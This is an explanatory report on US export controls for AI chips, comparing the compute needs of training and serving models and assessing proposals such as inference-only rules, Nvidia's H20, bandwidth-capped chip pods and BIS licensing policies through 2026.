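# Allowing AI inference abroad while restricting frontier training

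## Training, serving and the proposal to export only one of them

An inference-only rule is a proposed condition on the export of American AI chips that would let data centers abroad use the chips to run finished AI models, but not to train new models at or near the best existing capability. The proposal is part of a longer dispute over US export controls, the licensing rules through which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who may buy advanced chips. Much of that dispute concerns China. Companies and governments worldwide want to use AI, and American firms want to sell it to them, but many American officials worry chiefly about a rival building its own frontier models. If running models and training them require different things from a chip, the United States could sell chips that are useful for inference but not for frontier training.

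### What the chips do

A language model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, copy it and train it further. Training is any computation that changes the weights. Inference, or serving, is running the model without changing them.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Engineers spread one model over thousands of chips and feed it a large amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts the next token at each position in a batch of text. The chips compare those predictions with the tokens that actually follow, then work backwards through the model to calculate how to change each weight to reduce the error. They must pool these corrections before the next step can begin, so they exchange a lot of data, and slow links between chips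 delay the whole run.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later. The model makes several attempts at a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code. A grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating each attempt, which researchers call a rollout, is inference, even though it happens during training.

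Serving a model requires less coordination across a data center than training one. The data center loads the fixed weights onto a group of chips and adds more copies as demand grows. Each copy processes a user's prompt and generates the reply one token at a time, with little need to exchange data with other copies. For this reason, Somala's *Ban the H20* considers China's scattered clusters of chips poorly suited to training a frontier model but quite usable for serving one.

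The operator can also choose how much computation to use on each query, which is called test-time compute. The model may reason at length before it answers, or make many attempts in parallel from which the system picks one. This gets better results from the same weights, but each answer costs more to produce. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a shift in the industry from scaling up pretraining to scaling up inference. Ord argues that the effect on governance depends on whether developers use the extra inference to serve customers or as part of a more complex training process inside the laboratory. An export rule that permits inference therefore leaves it unclear whether inference used for training is also allowed.

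### Counting the computation

The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Two rules of thumb, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out, give the approximate cost of each activity. Write N for the number of parameters (another name for the weights) and D for the number of training tokens:

- Training costs about 6 × N × D FLOP.
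- Serving costs about 2 × N FLOP per token.

The factor of two arises because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token in a forward pass through the model. Training also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-generating model, explains that this is because the chips must compute gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs to each layer. Training therefore takes about six operations per weight per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

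N here counts only active parameters, the weights each token passes through, which in many large models are only part of the total. The formulas also leave out attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, put attention at typically under 10% of total compute for the models it covered, which was reasonable for short texts. In the fuller formula from Kaplan and colleagues, however, attention takes as much compute as everything else once the text's length in tokens reaches twelve times the model's internal width. For a width of 8,192, that is about 98,000 tokens, which a long document or a coding agent's working history can reach.

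Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Serving it takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a service that handles a trillion tokens a day uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP daily and matches the entire training run in about 45 days. At any model size, serving three tokens takes about as much compute as training on one, so a service matches the training run once it has handled about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on.

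Serving is an even larger load when measured in chips. Somala estimates that chips reach only about 10% of their peak arithmetic rate when they generate text, against 30 to 50% in training, because they spend so much time fetching data from memory. If each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, 10,000 chips running at 40% of peak finish the training run in 26 days. Serving a trillion tokens a day at 10% of peak keeps about 23,000 chips busy around the clock. That is probably an overestimate, since chips read prompts more efficiently than they write replies, but it gives the scale. If the links between them were fast enough, those 23,000 chips could train the same model in about eleven days. A country that imports enough general-purpose hardware to serve a popular model has therefore, on paper, imported enough to train one.

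### Where the doctrine comes from

Before 2022, American policymakers generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies, according to *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026). Sullivan (2022), then President Biden's national security advisor, abandoned that "sliding scale" in a speech on September 16, 2022, saying the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. BIS issued sweeping controls on chips for China three weeks later, on October 7. At a public briefing the following week, it tied the controls to Sullivan's phrase, the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported.

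The 2022 controls did not separate training from serving. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified them by citing China's use of advanced chips and supercomputers for weapons, military decision-making and surveillance. According to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a chip needed a license if it could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. CSIS interpreted the second condition as an attempt to single out chips for the data centers that both train and run large models.

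Training became the explicit concern in 2023. Nvidia had kept selling slightly weaker chips to Chinese customers, and according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, BIS found that these offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS tightened the thresholds that October. In December, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo gave what is probably the clearest official statement of the doctrine, in a Reuters interview carried by Cyprus Mail (2023). She said Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China because most would serve commercial purposes, but it could not sell the most powerful ones, which "would enable China to train their frontier models". Raimondo still distinguished chips by their performance, while an inference-only rule goes further and distinguishes between uses of a chip.

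Leicht makes the fullest strategic argument for the policy in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with reduced computing power and ample memory. Leicht argues that China has adapted to controls on frontier development because its plans rest mainly on spreading AI through the economy. A ban on inference chips would directly disrupt those plans. Beijing might see it as an attempt to hold back Chinese growth and respond in ways that leave the United States worse off, perhaps through sabotage, a state-run AI program or wider controls on critical materials. Leicht also argues that Chinese firms have less reason to build their own closely integrated hardware and software if they can buy Nvidia's chips. Leicht presents these arguments as the best case for exports without quite endorsing it.

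Raimondo's distinction fits Leicht's account well, but the October 2022 rule does not, because it denied China chips for serving as well as training. There is also disagreement about whether dependence on American hardware can last. Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary in the second Trump administration, defended H20 sales as a way to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, which reports the remark, doubts that Beijing will allow that dependence. Loosening American controls whenever Chinese chips improve would also give China another reason to improve them.

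Somala rejects the division between training and inference. Reasoning models use more inference to produce better answers, and those answers can become training data for the next model. Automated AI researchers would also use inference to design experiments. On this view, a control that leaves inference unrestricted does not cover a growing part of AI development.

### Three kinds of export

The proposal covers three quite different arrangements, and a rule that works for one may fail for another.

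In the first, American companies sell chips into China. The buyer physically holds the chips, and American officials can inspect them only if the Chinese government allows it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider licenses for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. Its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) lists the conditions: the exports must not reduce supply to American customers, the buyer must have compliance procedures that include customer screening, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. None of these conditions stops a buyer from training a model.

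Few such sales have followed. The think tank Brookings found that Chinese companies had bought no H200s by mid-May 2026 because Beijing objected, although Washington had approved sales to ten of them. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to the country by mid-November. However, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that Nvidia chips drawing a total of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China despite the controls.

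The second arrangement is rental, in which a Chinese company uses chips in a third country, such as Malaysia, over the internet, and the hardware never enters China. CFR's *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy* (2025) describes how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could legally gain access to American AI technology this way in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Rental is easier to police than a sale because the data center's operator knows who the customer is, can see at least some of what the customer's jobs look like, and can cut off access. This control also makes rental less attractive to China, as Leicht notes, since a government that regards computing power as the basis of its economy is unlikely to want a foreign supplier to be able to cut it off. The United States moved to close this route in 2026, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China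 rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

In the third arrangement, a partner country hosts American models, as in the large data centers planned for the Gulf. An American company supplies the model and may also run the chips. The host wants access to AI services, and the United States wants the business and influence that come with providing them. The risks are also different. Someone could steal the weights, divert the chips to China, or later use the site to train a rival model.

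The Biden administration's "diffusion" rule of January 2025 came close to an inference-only policy for these countries. According to CFR, the rule was meant to keep most of American companies' advanced training in the United States and a small group of close allies, while letting the companies export chips and AI services much more widely. It also required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about eleven times the compute used for the training run in the worked example. Rhodium Group reported that by the summer of 2025 the Trump administration was preparing to rewrite the rule.

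### Two tests for the rule

To enforce an inference-only rule, officials have to define frontier training, distinguish it from permitted work, and prevent buyers from doing it after delivery. One approach is to build the restriction into the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inference-only chips as moderately feasible within one to four years, but warns that users could probably repurpose some of today's inference chips for training without much effort. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, suggests selling chips in fixed sets and limiting the bandwidth between them, which would hinder training because it requires heavy data exchange.

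Regulators could also monitor how exported chips are used. CNAS (2024), a national security think tank, sees on-chip mechanisms as a way to replace broad export bans with controls on particular users and uses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) similarly argues that regulators would have less need to keep a chip from a rival if they could be confident about what it was doing. That confidence is harder to get in a Chinese data center than in one that an American company runs in a partner country.

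Even if enforced, the policy would succeed only if it preserved an American lead, which can be defined in different ways. Raimondo was concerned with the ability to build the best models, and someone who shares that concern could accept large exports as long as none of the chips trained a frontier model. Phillips-Robins and Tan look at total computing power, and estimate that the United States has roughly ten times as much as China. They argue that a larger stock of chips supports more research, more customers and more government influence over how AI develops. By their measure, a chip sold into China narrows the lead even if it is never used to train a model.

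## Chips built to serve models but not to train them

The most direct way to enforce an inference-only rule is to export a chip that serves models well and trains them poorly. Nvidia's H20 is the main example. The idea is plausible because training and serving strain different parts of a chip. Training speed depends mainly on the chip's arithmetic and its links to other chips, because the chip uses each weight it fetches from memory on thousands of tokens at once. The speed of generating text depends mainly on the chip's memory.

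### Reading the prompt and writing the reply

A chip answers a query in two stages, the first of which is reading the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available at the start, so the chip can process them in parallel, much as it would in training, and this stage's speed is limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic. The chip stores intermediate results for each token in what is called the key-value cache, and uses them when processing later tokens.

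The chip then generates the reply one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. For every token, it must read the weights and the whole cache from memory again, but it performs only about two operations with each weight. The arithmetic units are therefore idle most of the time, and the speed of this step is limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip reads its memory.

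The H20 does arithmetic much more slowly than the H100, the Nvidia chip that American companies were buying when the H20 came out, but its memory is slightly better. The H20's arithmetic and link speeds below come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, and the memory figures come from Somala. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* provides a cross-check on the H100's arithmetic speed, since it puts the H200, a similar chip with faster memory, at over six times the H20's processing power.

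| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 148 | about 1,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 |
| Links to neighboring chips (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 |

A model with 30 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 60 gigabytes. Reading a 10,000-token prompt takes two operations per weight for each token, or 6 × 10^14 in total. At peak speed the H100 does this in 0.6 seconds and the H20 in about 4. To write one token, the H100 needs about 18 milliseconds to fetch the weights and the H20 needs 15. The arithmetic for that token takes less than half a millisecond even on the H20, so the H20 writes about 67 tokens a second and the H100 about 56. Real chips fall short of these peaks, but the comparison roughly holds.

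That 18% advantage is close to the figure that critics of H20 exports usually quote. In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported that one of Nvidia's new chips for China, not yet in mass production, was over 20% faster than the H100 at inference. IFP later relied on their report. Somala adds that the advantage applies at low batch sizes, where the H20 generates 20% more tokens per second at peak, with 25% less delay between tokens.

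A chip can write replies to many users at once, in a group called a batch. It reads the weights once per step and uses them for every reply, so a larger batch means more arithmetic for each byte read. In the example, counting only the weights, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous replies and the H100 at nearly 300. But the conversations' caches often fill the memory first. If each cache takes 2 gigabytes, the H100 has room for 10 conversations beside the weights and the H20 has room for 18. Either chip takes about 24 milliseconds to read its full memory, so the H20 writes about 750 tokens a second and the H100 about 425.

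A different model design can reverse this result. According to Somala, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has an attention method that shrinks the cache by over 90%. If each cache in the example takes 0.2 gigabytes, the H100 can hold 100 conversations and the H20 180, but the H20 is now limited by its arithmetic speed. It writes about 2,500 tokens a second, compared with about 4,250 for the H100. Even with this method, Somala expects memory to remain the limit for very long texts, such as those that reasoning models and agents produce. The H20's advantage therefore depends on the workload, and software developers can still change which workloads benefit after the chip has shipped.

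The broader trend still favored such chips. Somala estimates that arithmetic performance has grown about threefold every two years and memory bandwidth only 1.6-fold. With each generation, more of a chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle while a model generates text, so a designer can remove much of that capacity and still have a good chip for serving models.

The H20's slower arithmetic makes training take much longer. The run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP that would take 10,000 H100-class chips 26 days would take 10,000 H20s about 176 days. To finish in 26 days, a developer would need some 68,000 H20s. But the H20 can still train models, and its links are as fast as the H100's, so a buyer who can afford enough H20s can make up the difference.

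### From the 2023 limits to the end of sales

Nvidia had already designed one set of chips around American limits. The October 2022 test applied only to chips with both high performance and fast links to other chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars*, Nvidia therefore lowered the link speed, left performance nearly unchanged, and shipped hundreds of thousands of the resulting A800 and H800 chips to China. Developers could still train models on these chips. IFP notes that DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in less than two months on 2,048 H800s.

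*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) removed link speed from the test when it took effect on November 17, 2023. The new test used total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles, and performance density, which divides TPP by the chip's area. The H20's TPP is 148 × 16, or about 2,370, against roughly 16,000 for the H100. Because neither measure covers link speed or memory, Nvidia could cut arithmetic speed, restore the fast links and fit more memory than the H100 had. Patel and colleagues described the new chips on November 9, before the rule took effect, and judged that they were exactly at the edge of both limits.

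Somala cites an estimate that Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China. The Chinese government was ambivalent about the chips from early on. Rhodium Group notes that energy-efficiency rules China's planning agency introduced in 2024 technically barred data centers from installing the H20, although the authorities may not have enforced them.

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. According to Rhodium Group, the government sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter on April 9, which lets BIS restrict a particular company's exports without writing a new rule. Washington raised tariffs on China to 125% the same day. But on April 14, *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* (Hausenloy, 2025) reported that officials had paused their plans for a restriction after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago with Nvidia's chief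 executive, Jensen Huang.

The administration reversed itself three months later. Nvidia said on July 14 that officials had assured it of licenses. Lutnick suggested the chips were a concession for Chinese rare-earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such exchange. On July 28 a group of policymakers and national security professionals protested in ARI's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* (2025), calling the H20 a powerful accelerator of China's frontier AI. BIS began to issue licenses only in August, according to ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025). The arrangement included a 15% export fee, as ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* explains.

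Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20 and of another reduced Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, apparently to promote domestic chips. IFP suggested that they might also have wanted leverage to obtain a better American chip. Some sales followed in 2026, after Washington had opened the way for the far more powerful H200. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes both the H20 and the H200, in the quarter before Nvidia halted shipments that November. That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centers in the quarter. The headline of Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) names the H200 as the chip Nvidia stopped selling to China.

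### The argument from doctrine and escalation

Leicht concedes much of the technical criticism, agreeing that H20s can help improve and customize finished models and that the line between inference and training has blurred. The argument for exports rests on how Beijing would interpret a ban. Nvidia designed, branded and sold the H20 for inference, and American officials had said they were not trying to hold back China's economy. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, repeated this in Beijing in 2024. If Washington restricts inference chips, Chinese officials may reasonably wonder whether it will next restrict electrical equipment, chips for factories or online access to American models.

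Leicht's argument can appeal even to people with no goodwill towards China. Anyone who thinks that the United States is ahead and that the competition is still mostly commercial has little to gain from a shock. The possible shocks Leicht lists include China moving against Taiwan sooner than it otherwise would, though Leicht admits that the details are unclear and claims only that Beijing would probably do something.

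The events of 2025 are a poor test of this. China restricted exports of rare earths and magnets during the roughly three months when H20 sales were stopped, but Rhodium Group attributes the restrictions to American guidance against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, issued in the middle of a tariff war. Beijing's later ban on buying H20s is harder to reconcile with the argument, since a government that considered the chip vital to its growth would have hesitated to ban it. Leicht treats early Chinese warnings against the H20 as a reaction to American wavering, which a firm commitment to inference exports might have reversed.

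Leicht also values exports for delaying a Chinese alternative to Nvidia, because AI improves faster when the people who design chips, write software and build models work closely together. Leicht thinks Chinese factories will eventually meet domestic demand whatever Washington does, so the decision affects only a few years. Exports would give China more inference now but a less well-integrated industry later. Leicht tends to think this is a good deal for the United States, and suspects that Chinese companies are making a mistake by buying.

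Rhodium Group doubts that the delay would be significant. Huawei is reportedly developing software that would let programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, run on its own Ascend chips. After three years of American controls, Chinese companies also have good reason to keep a domestic supplier in business even while they buy from Nvidia.

Leicht's own main doubt about selling H20s to China is that it could help China export Huawei chips. The Trump administration wants other countries to build on American chips and software before China has a rival product to offer. China is unlikely to sell many Huawei chips abroad while it is short of them at home, but each H20 it imports could free a comparable Huawei chip for a foreign customer. H20 exports could therefore undermine the administration's goal, and Leicht finds no answer to this objection.

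Renting H20s to Chinese customers from data centers abroad would avoid part of the problem, since Nvidia would keep its revenue and the chips would stay outside Chinese control. Leicht likes the suggestion but doubts that it would reassure Beijing, because access could be cut off. A cap on China's total computing power would count inference chips, because they free other chips for training. Leicht doubts that Washington could present such a cap as a narrow security measure.

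### 1.3 million chips and the supercomputer limit

IFP reached the opposite conclusion in April 2025, mainly because of the number of chips involved. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s. At about $12,000 each, that came to about 1.3 million chips, which would have more than doubled China's stock of H20s. Hausenloy describes the $16 billion as completed sales, but IFP's account of pending orders fits better with the restriction that followed.

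IFP finds the order over six times as large as Colossus, the xAI data center in Memphis that was then the largest AI cluster. That comparison counts chips, and Colossus used H100s. In arithmetic throughput, 1.3 million H20s equal about 190,000 H100s, which is roughly the size of Colossus. That is still a lot of training hardware. A tenth of the order, running at 40% of peak, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about five months if its owner could connect the chips well enough. Leicht's claim that H20s alone cannot produce a competitive frontier model is therefore reasonable for a small shipment but doubtful for one of this size.

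IFP's legal argument relies on an older BIS rule that prohibits exporting chips like the H20 for use in a Chinese "supercomputer". The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second, or 100 quadrillion 64-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP puts the H20 at 74 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 2,700 chips would reach the threshold. It estimates that they would occupy about 15,300 cubic feet, well within the volume the rule specifies. To comply, the three companies would have had to split their order among nearly 500 separate clusters, which IFP considers very unlikely because large clusters are more efficient.

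The figure of 2,700 is based on the chip's speed of 74 trillion in TF32, a format that simplifies 32-bit numbers to make AI calculations faster. IFP also lists an ordinary 32-bit speed of 44 trillion, which would raise the ceiling to about 4,500 chips. An order of 1.3 million would still require almost 300 clusters. The rule also applies regardless of what a cluster does, so it would prohibit a large center that only served models.

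IFP's evidence that Tencent had already broken the limit is circumstantial. A software repository that Tencent published for its Hunyuan-Large model mentions H20s, which is good evidence that Tencent did some training on them, but the accompanying instructions cover only fine-tuning, the smaller stage of training that adapts a finished model. IFP infers that Tencent also used H20s for pretraining, and cites an independent analysis in support. Tencent did not disclose how long the training took, and the size of its cluster is an estimate. IFP calculates that a run of 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP would have taken four to nine months on fewer than 2,700 H20s, depending on how efficiently Tencent used them. Because DeepSeek trained a model of similar size in under two months, IFP concludes that Tencent probably had a larger cluster. That inference is weaker with a ceiling of 4,500 chips, because the same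 calculation then gives about two to five months.

The government appears to have accepted the legal argument. Soon after IFP published its analysis, Nvidia disclosed that officials had told it the exports violated the supercomputer restriction. Officials therefore formally stopped the H20 under a rule about cluster size that predated the order, so the change of doctrine was less sharp than Leicht suggests. Three months later, though, officials described the ban as a bargaining chip.

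IFP disagrees with Leicht about what the United States would give up by selling H20s to China. It says Nvidia could not make enough chips for all its customers, so each H20 for China used manufacturing capacity that could have supplied an American buyer. It also saw no adequate Chinese substitute. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, reportedly had about 60% of the H100's performance at inference, and Huawei may have had parts for only about a million of them. IFP's larger objection, which Somala shares, is that inference now helps build models, while the controls still limited only arithmetic performance. It recommended limiting memory bandwidth too. BIS has since done so in its January 2026 policy for H200-class chips, which covers only chips with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips*.

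### Limiting how many chips can work together

A buyer can compensate for the H20's limited processing power by linking more chips. The "fixed set" proposal, which Kulp and colleagues introduced in 2024, would prevent that. The manufacturer would sell chips in sealed groups, or pods, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* explains that a chip would shut down if it detected an unauthorized connection. In a more flexible version, chips would check one another's cryptographic identities and keep the group within a size cap that a regulator could raise or lower.

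This could work because pods that train together must exchange corrections for every weight, whereas a pod that serves users exchanges only text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* works through the figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion weights, using pods of 128 H100s:

- Ordinary training sends about 810 gigabytes of corrections in each direction every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second.
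- Serving takes in about 85 kilobytes of text per second, roughly 1.5 million times less.
- The suggested cap is 125 kilobytes per second, or one megabit.

Developers can reduce the training traffic considerably by having each pod take many training steps before it shares results, and by compressing what it sends. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that each technique cuts traffic a hundredfold, which brings the requirement down to 13.1 megabytes per second. The evidence for these reductions comes from much smaller models. In one experiment, a model with 150 million weights trained about as well when pods shared results only every 500 steps. A model with 1.1 billion weights did slightly worse when pods shared results every 125 steps. The evidence for compression comes from fine-tuning.

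Because of such progress, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers fixed sets increasingly questionable as a long-term measure. A stricter bandwidth cap makes this problem less serious. An ordinary network cable carries at least 125 megabytes per second, so a rule that only required slow cables would already fail given the assumed savings. The one-megabit cap would still slow such a run about a hundredfold, but it would not stop the pods from sending out rollouts for reinforcement learning, since rollouts are text.

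The cap is so strict that loading Llama 405B into a pod would take about 75 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests a physical switch that briefly restores full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. A developer could try to share training results during those windows, but at 6.2 seconds a step, each pod would take about 28,000 steps between windows without sharing results, far more than the experiments tested.

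Large models make it hard to choose a pod size. To serve a model quickly, the linked chips must hold all of its weights in memory. Llama 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes and eight H20s hold 768, so eight of either chip can serve it only if the operator compresses the weights. Models that use only some of their weights for each token still need all of them in memory. A model with two trillion weights, at one byte each, would fill 25 H100s, not counting the memory needed for users' caches. Serving also becomes more efficient as more chips are linked, up to perhaps 128, and Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system links 72.

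Limiting pods to eight chips would keep foreign customers from running the largest models well, but allowing 128 would leave them considerable capacity for training. Meta used groups of 128 H100s for most of Llama 405B's pretraining, with each group working on its own share of the data. A pod of that size could do the work of one such group, but it would not be connected to the others. A pod of 128 H100s would need about five and a half years for a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and one of 128 H20s would need nearly 38 years. If each chip were ten times as fast as an H100, the pod would finish in under seven months. Limiting the links between chips is therefore much safer when the chips are also slow at arithmetic. As hardware improved, regulators would have to reduce the pod size or the chip speed, even as larger models required bigger pods.

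Enforcement would be hardest for chips sold into China, where the owner could open the hardware without the regulator seeing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that a few compromised devices might be enough to defeat the restriction, since they could carry combined corrections from one pod to another. Chips in large clusters also break down regularly, and it is unclear how to let an owner replace them without also letting the owner enlarge the pod. These problems are smaller for chips rented in third countries and for American-run data centers in partner countries, where the operator installs the cables and replaces broken chips, and the customer never touches the hardware.

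## Export rules that restrict by purpose, quantity or customer

BIS can also attach legal conditions to the export of chips that are fully capable of training a model. None of its recent rules simply permits inference and forbids frontier training. Most rely on facts an exporter can find out before shipping, such as how many chips a customer wants or where the customer's parent company is headquartered. Those facts are only loosely related to whether the chips will train a model or serve one.

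Most of the rules refer to Country Group D:5, BIS's list of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, which includes China, Iran and North Korea. BIS usually adds Macau by name. The rules tend to cover companies as well as places, so a Malaysian subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing.

### Purpose: training for customers from embargoed countries

BIS came closest to a rule about purpose in May 2025. On May 13 it announced that it would withdraw the Biden administration's diffusion rule and published three guidance documents, listed in Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). One was a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) treats this statement as a companion to the withdrawal.

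BIS reasoned that companies from D:5 countries could use advanced chips to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It warned exporters that they might need a license to supply a cloud provider if they knew that the provider would train a model for such a company and that the model would serve one of those purposes. The warning also covered chips that a provider already owned and later used for such training, and Americans who helped with it.

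The statement separates training from inference. Its warning did not cover a provider that only ran a finished model for the same customer, although BIS's general controls on weapons work still applied. But the statement is a poor template for an inference-only rule, because its coverage of training depends mainly on the weapons condition. It covers a small model trained on eight chips to help design missiles, but not a frontier model trained on 50,000 chips for ordinary consumers, unless the exporter knows of a military use.

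The statement also depends on what the exporter knows. Under American export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid responsibility by not asking. But a cloud provider buying chips that will run for years can seldom say which future jobs will be training. A general-purpose model also has no single end use when its developer trains it.

### Quantity: the diffusion rule

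The diffusion rule of January 2025 limited the quantity of chips instead. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended chip licensing to the whole world and added a control on the weights of certain closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. Close allies could import chips with few restrictions, and D:5 countries remained shut out. Most other countries received an allocation measured in TPP, the product of a chip's speed and the bit length of the numbers it processes.

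An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 15,824. It performs roughly twice as many 8-bit operations, so the TPP is about the same at either precision. Dividing a legal limit in TPP by 15,824 converts it to H100s.

Faegre Drinker (2025) describes an exception for small orders, under which a single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,700 H100s. BIS did not consider that amount a significant security risk. The basic allocation for a country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The table shows how long clusters at these two limits, and at the threshold of the rule now in force, would need for two training runs, assuming 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed.

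| Limit | TPP | H100s | Run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP | Run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule, data center threshold | 12 million | about 760 | 11 months | 10.6 years |
| Diffusion rule, one buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 5 months | 4.7 years |
| Diffusion rule, one country, 2025–27 | 790 million | about 50,000 | 5 days | 8 weeks |

A developer that trained in 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve these times, since the chips would perform twice as many operations for the same TPP.

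The buyer's exception would have kept a single company well below the largest training runs of the time, at least in its first year. The country allocation would have done so only if the chips were spread among many owners. Both limits applied regardless of how the owner used the chips. A buyer could use all 1,700 chips for training, but a buyer who wanted 5,000 to run a chatbot needed another authorization.

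BIS also offered larger amounts to operators that passed a security review, which it called validated end users. Under the guidelines for these operators, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, an operator with worldwide approval could place no more than 25% of its computing power outside the United States and its close allies. This cap favors inference abroad, since a company that must keep three quarters of its chips at home or in allied countries will probably do its largest training runs there, though BIS did not require it to. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the rule was meant to give countries and companies that accepted security conditions access to both the best American models and the large clusters needed to train them.

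The control on weights applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It mainly restricted inference, because a company cannot serve a model from a foreign data center without placing the weights there. BIS made exceptions for companies from the United States and close allies. BIS also extended the control to weights produced abroad with American chips, so a developer could lawfully train a model above the threshold in a foreign country but still need a license to export its weights.

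BIS explained in its questions and answers on the rule that it wanted a three-year schedule to give industry some predictability, but declined to set allocations for later years because the technology and the security situation were changing. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. BIS never enforced the rule and announced its withdrawal two days before that deadline, but much of the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes the resulting uncertainty about which parts still applied, particularly those that repeated older guidance. BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on weights, on November 19, 2026.

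### Case by case: the H200 rule

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, covers chips sold into China. It replaced a presumption that BIS would deny export licenses with case-by-case review. Besides capping memory bandwidth, the policy requires a TPP below 21,000. The H200 is comfortably under this limit because its arithmetic speed is about the same as the H100's. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS names, is only narrowly under it.

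The rule treats training and inference alike. No condition forbids training or limits the size of the model a buyer may train. The rule mentions inference once, in the preamble, where BIS requires the receiving facility to manage and limit the computing services it rents out, "including AI model training and inference", to keep out unauthorized users.

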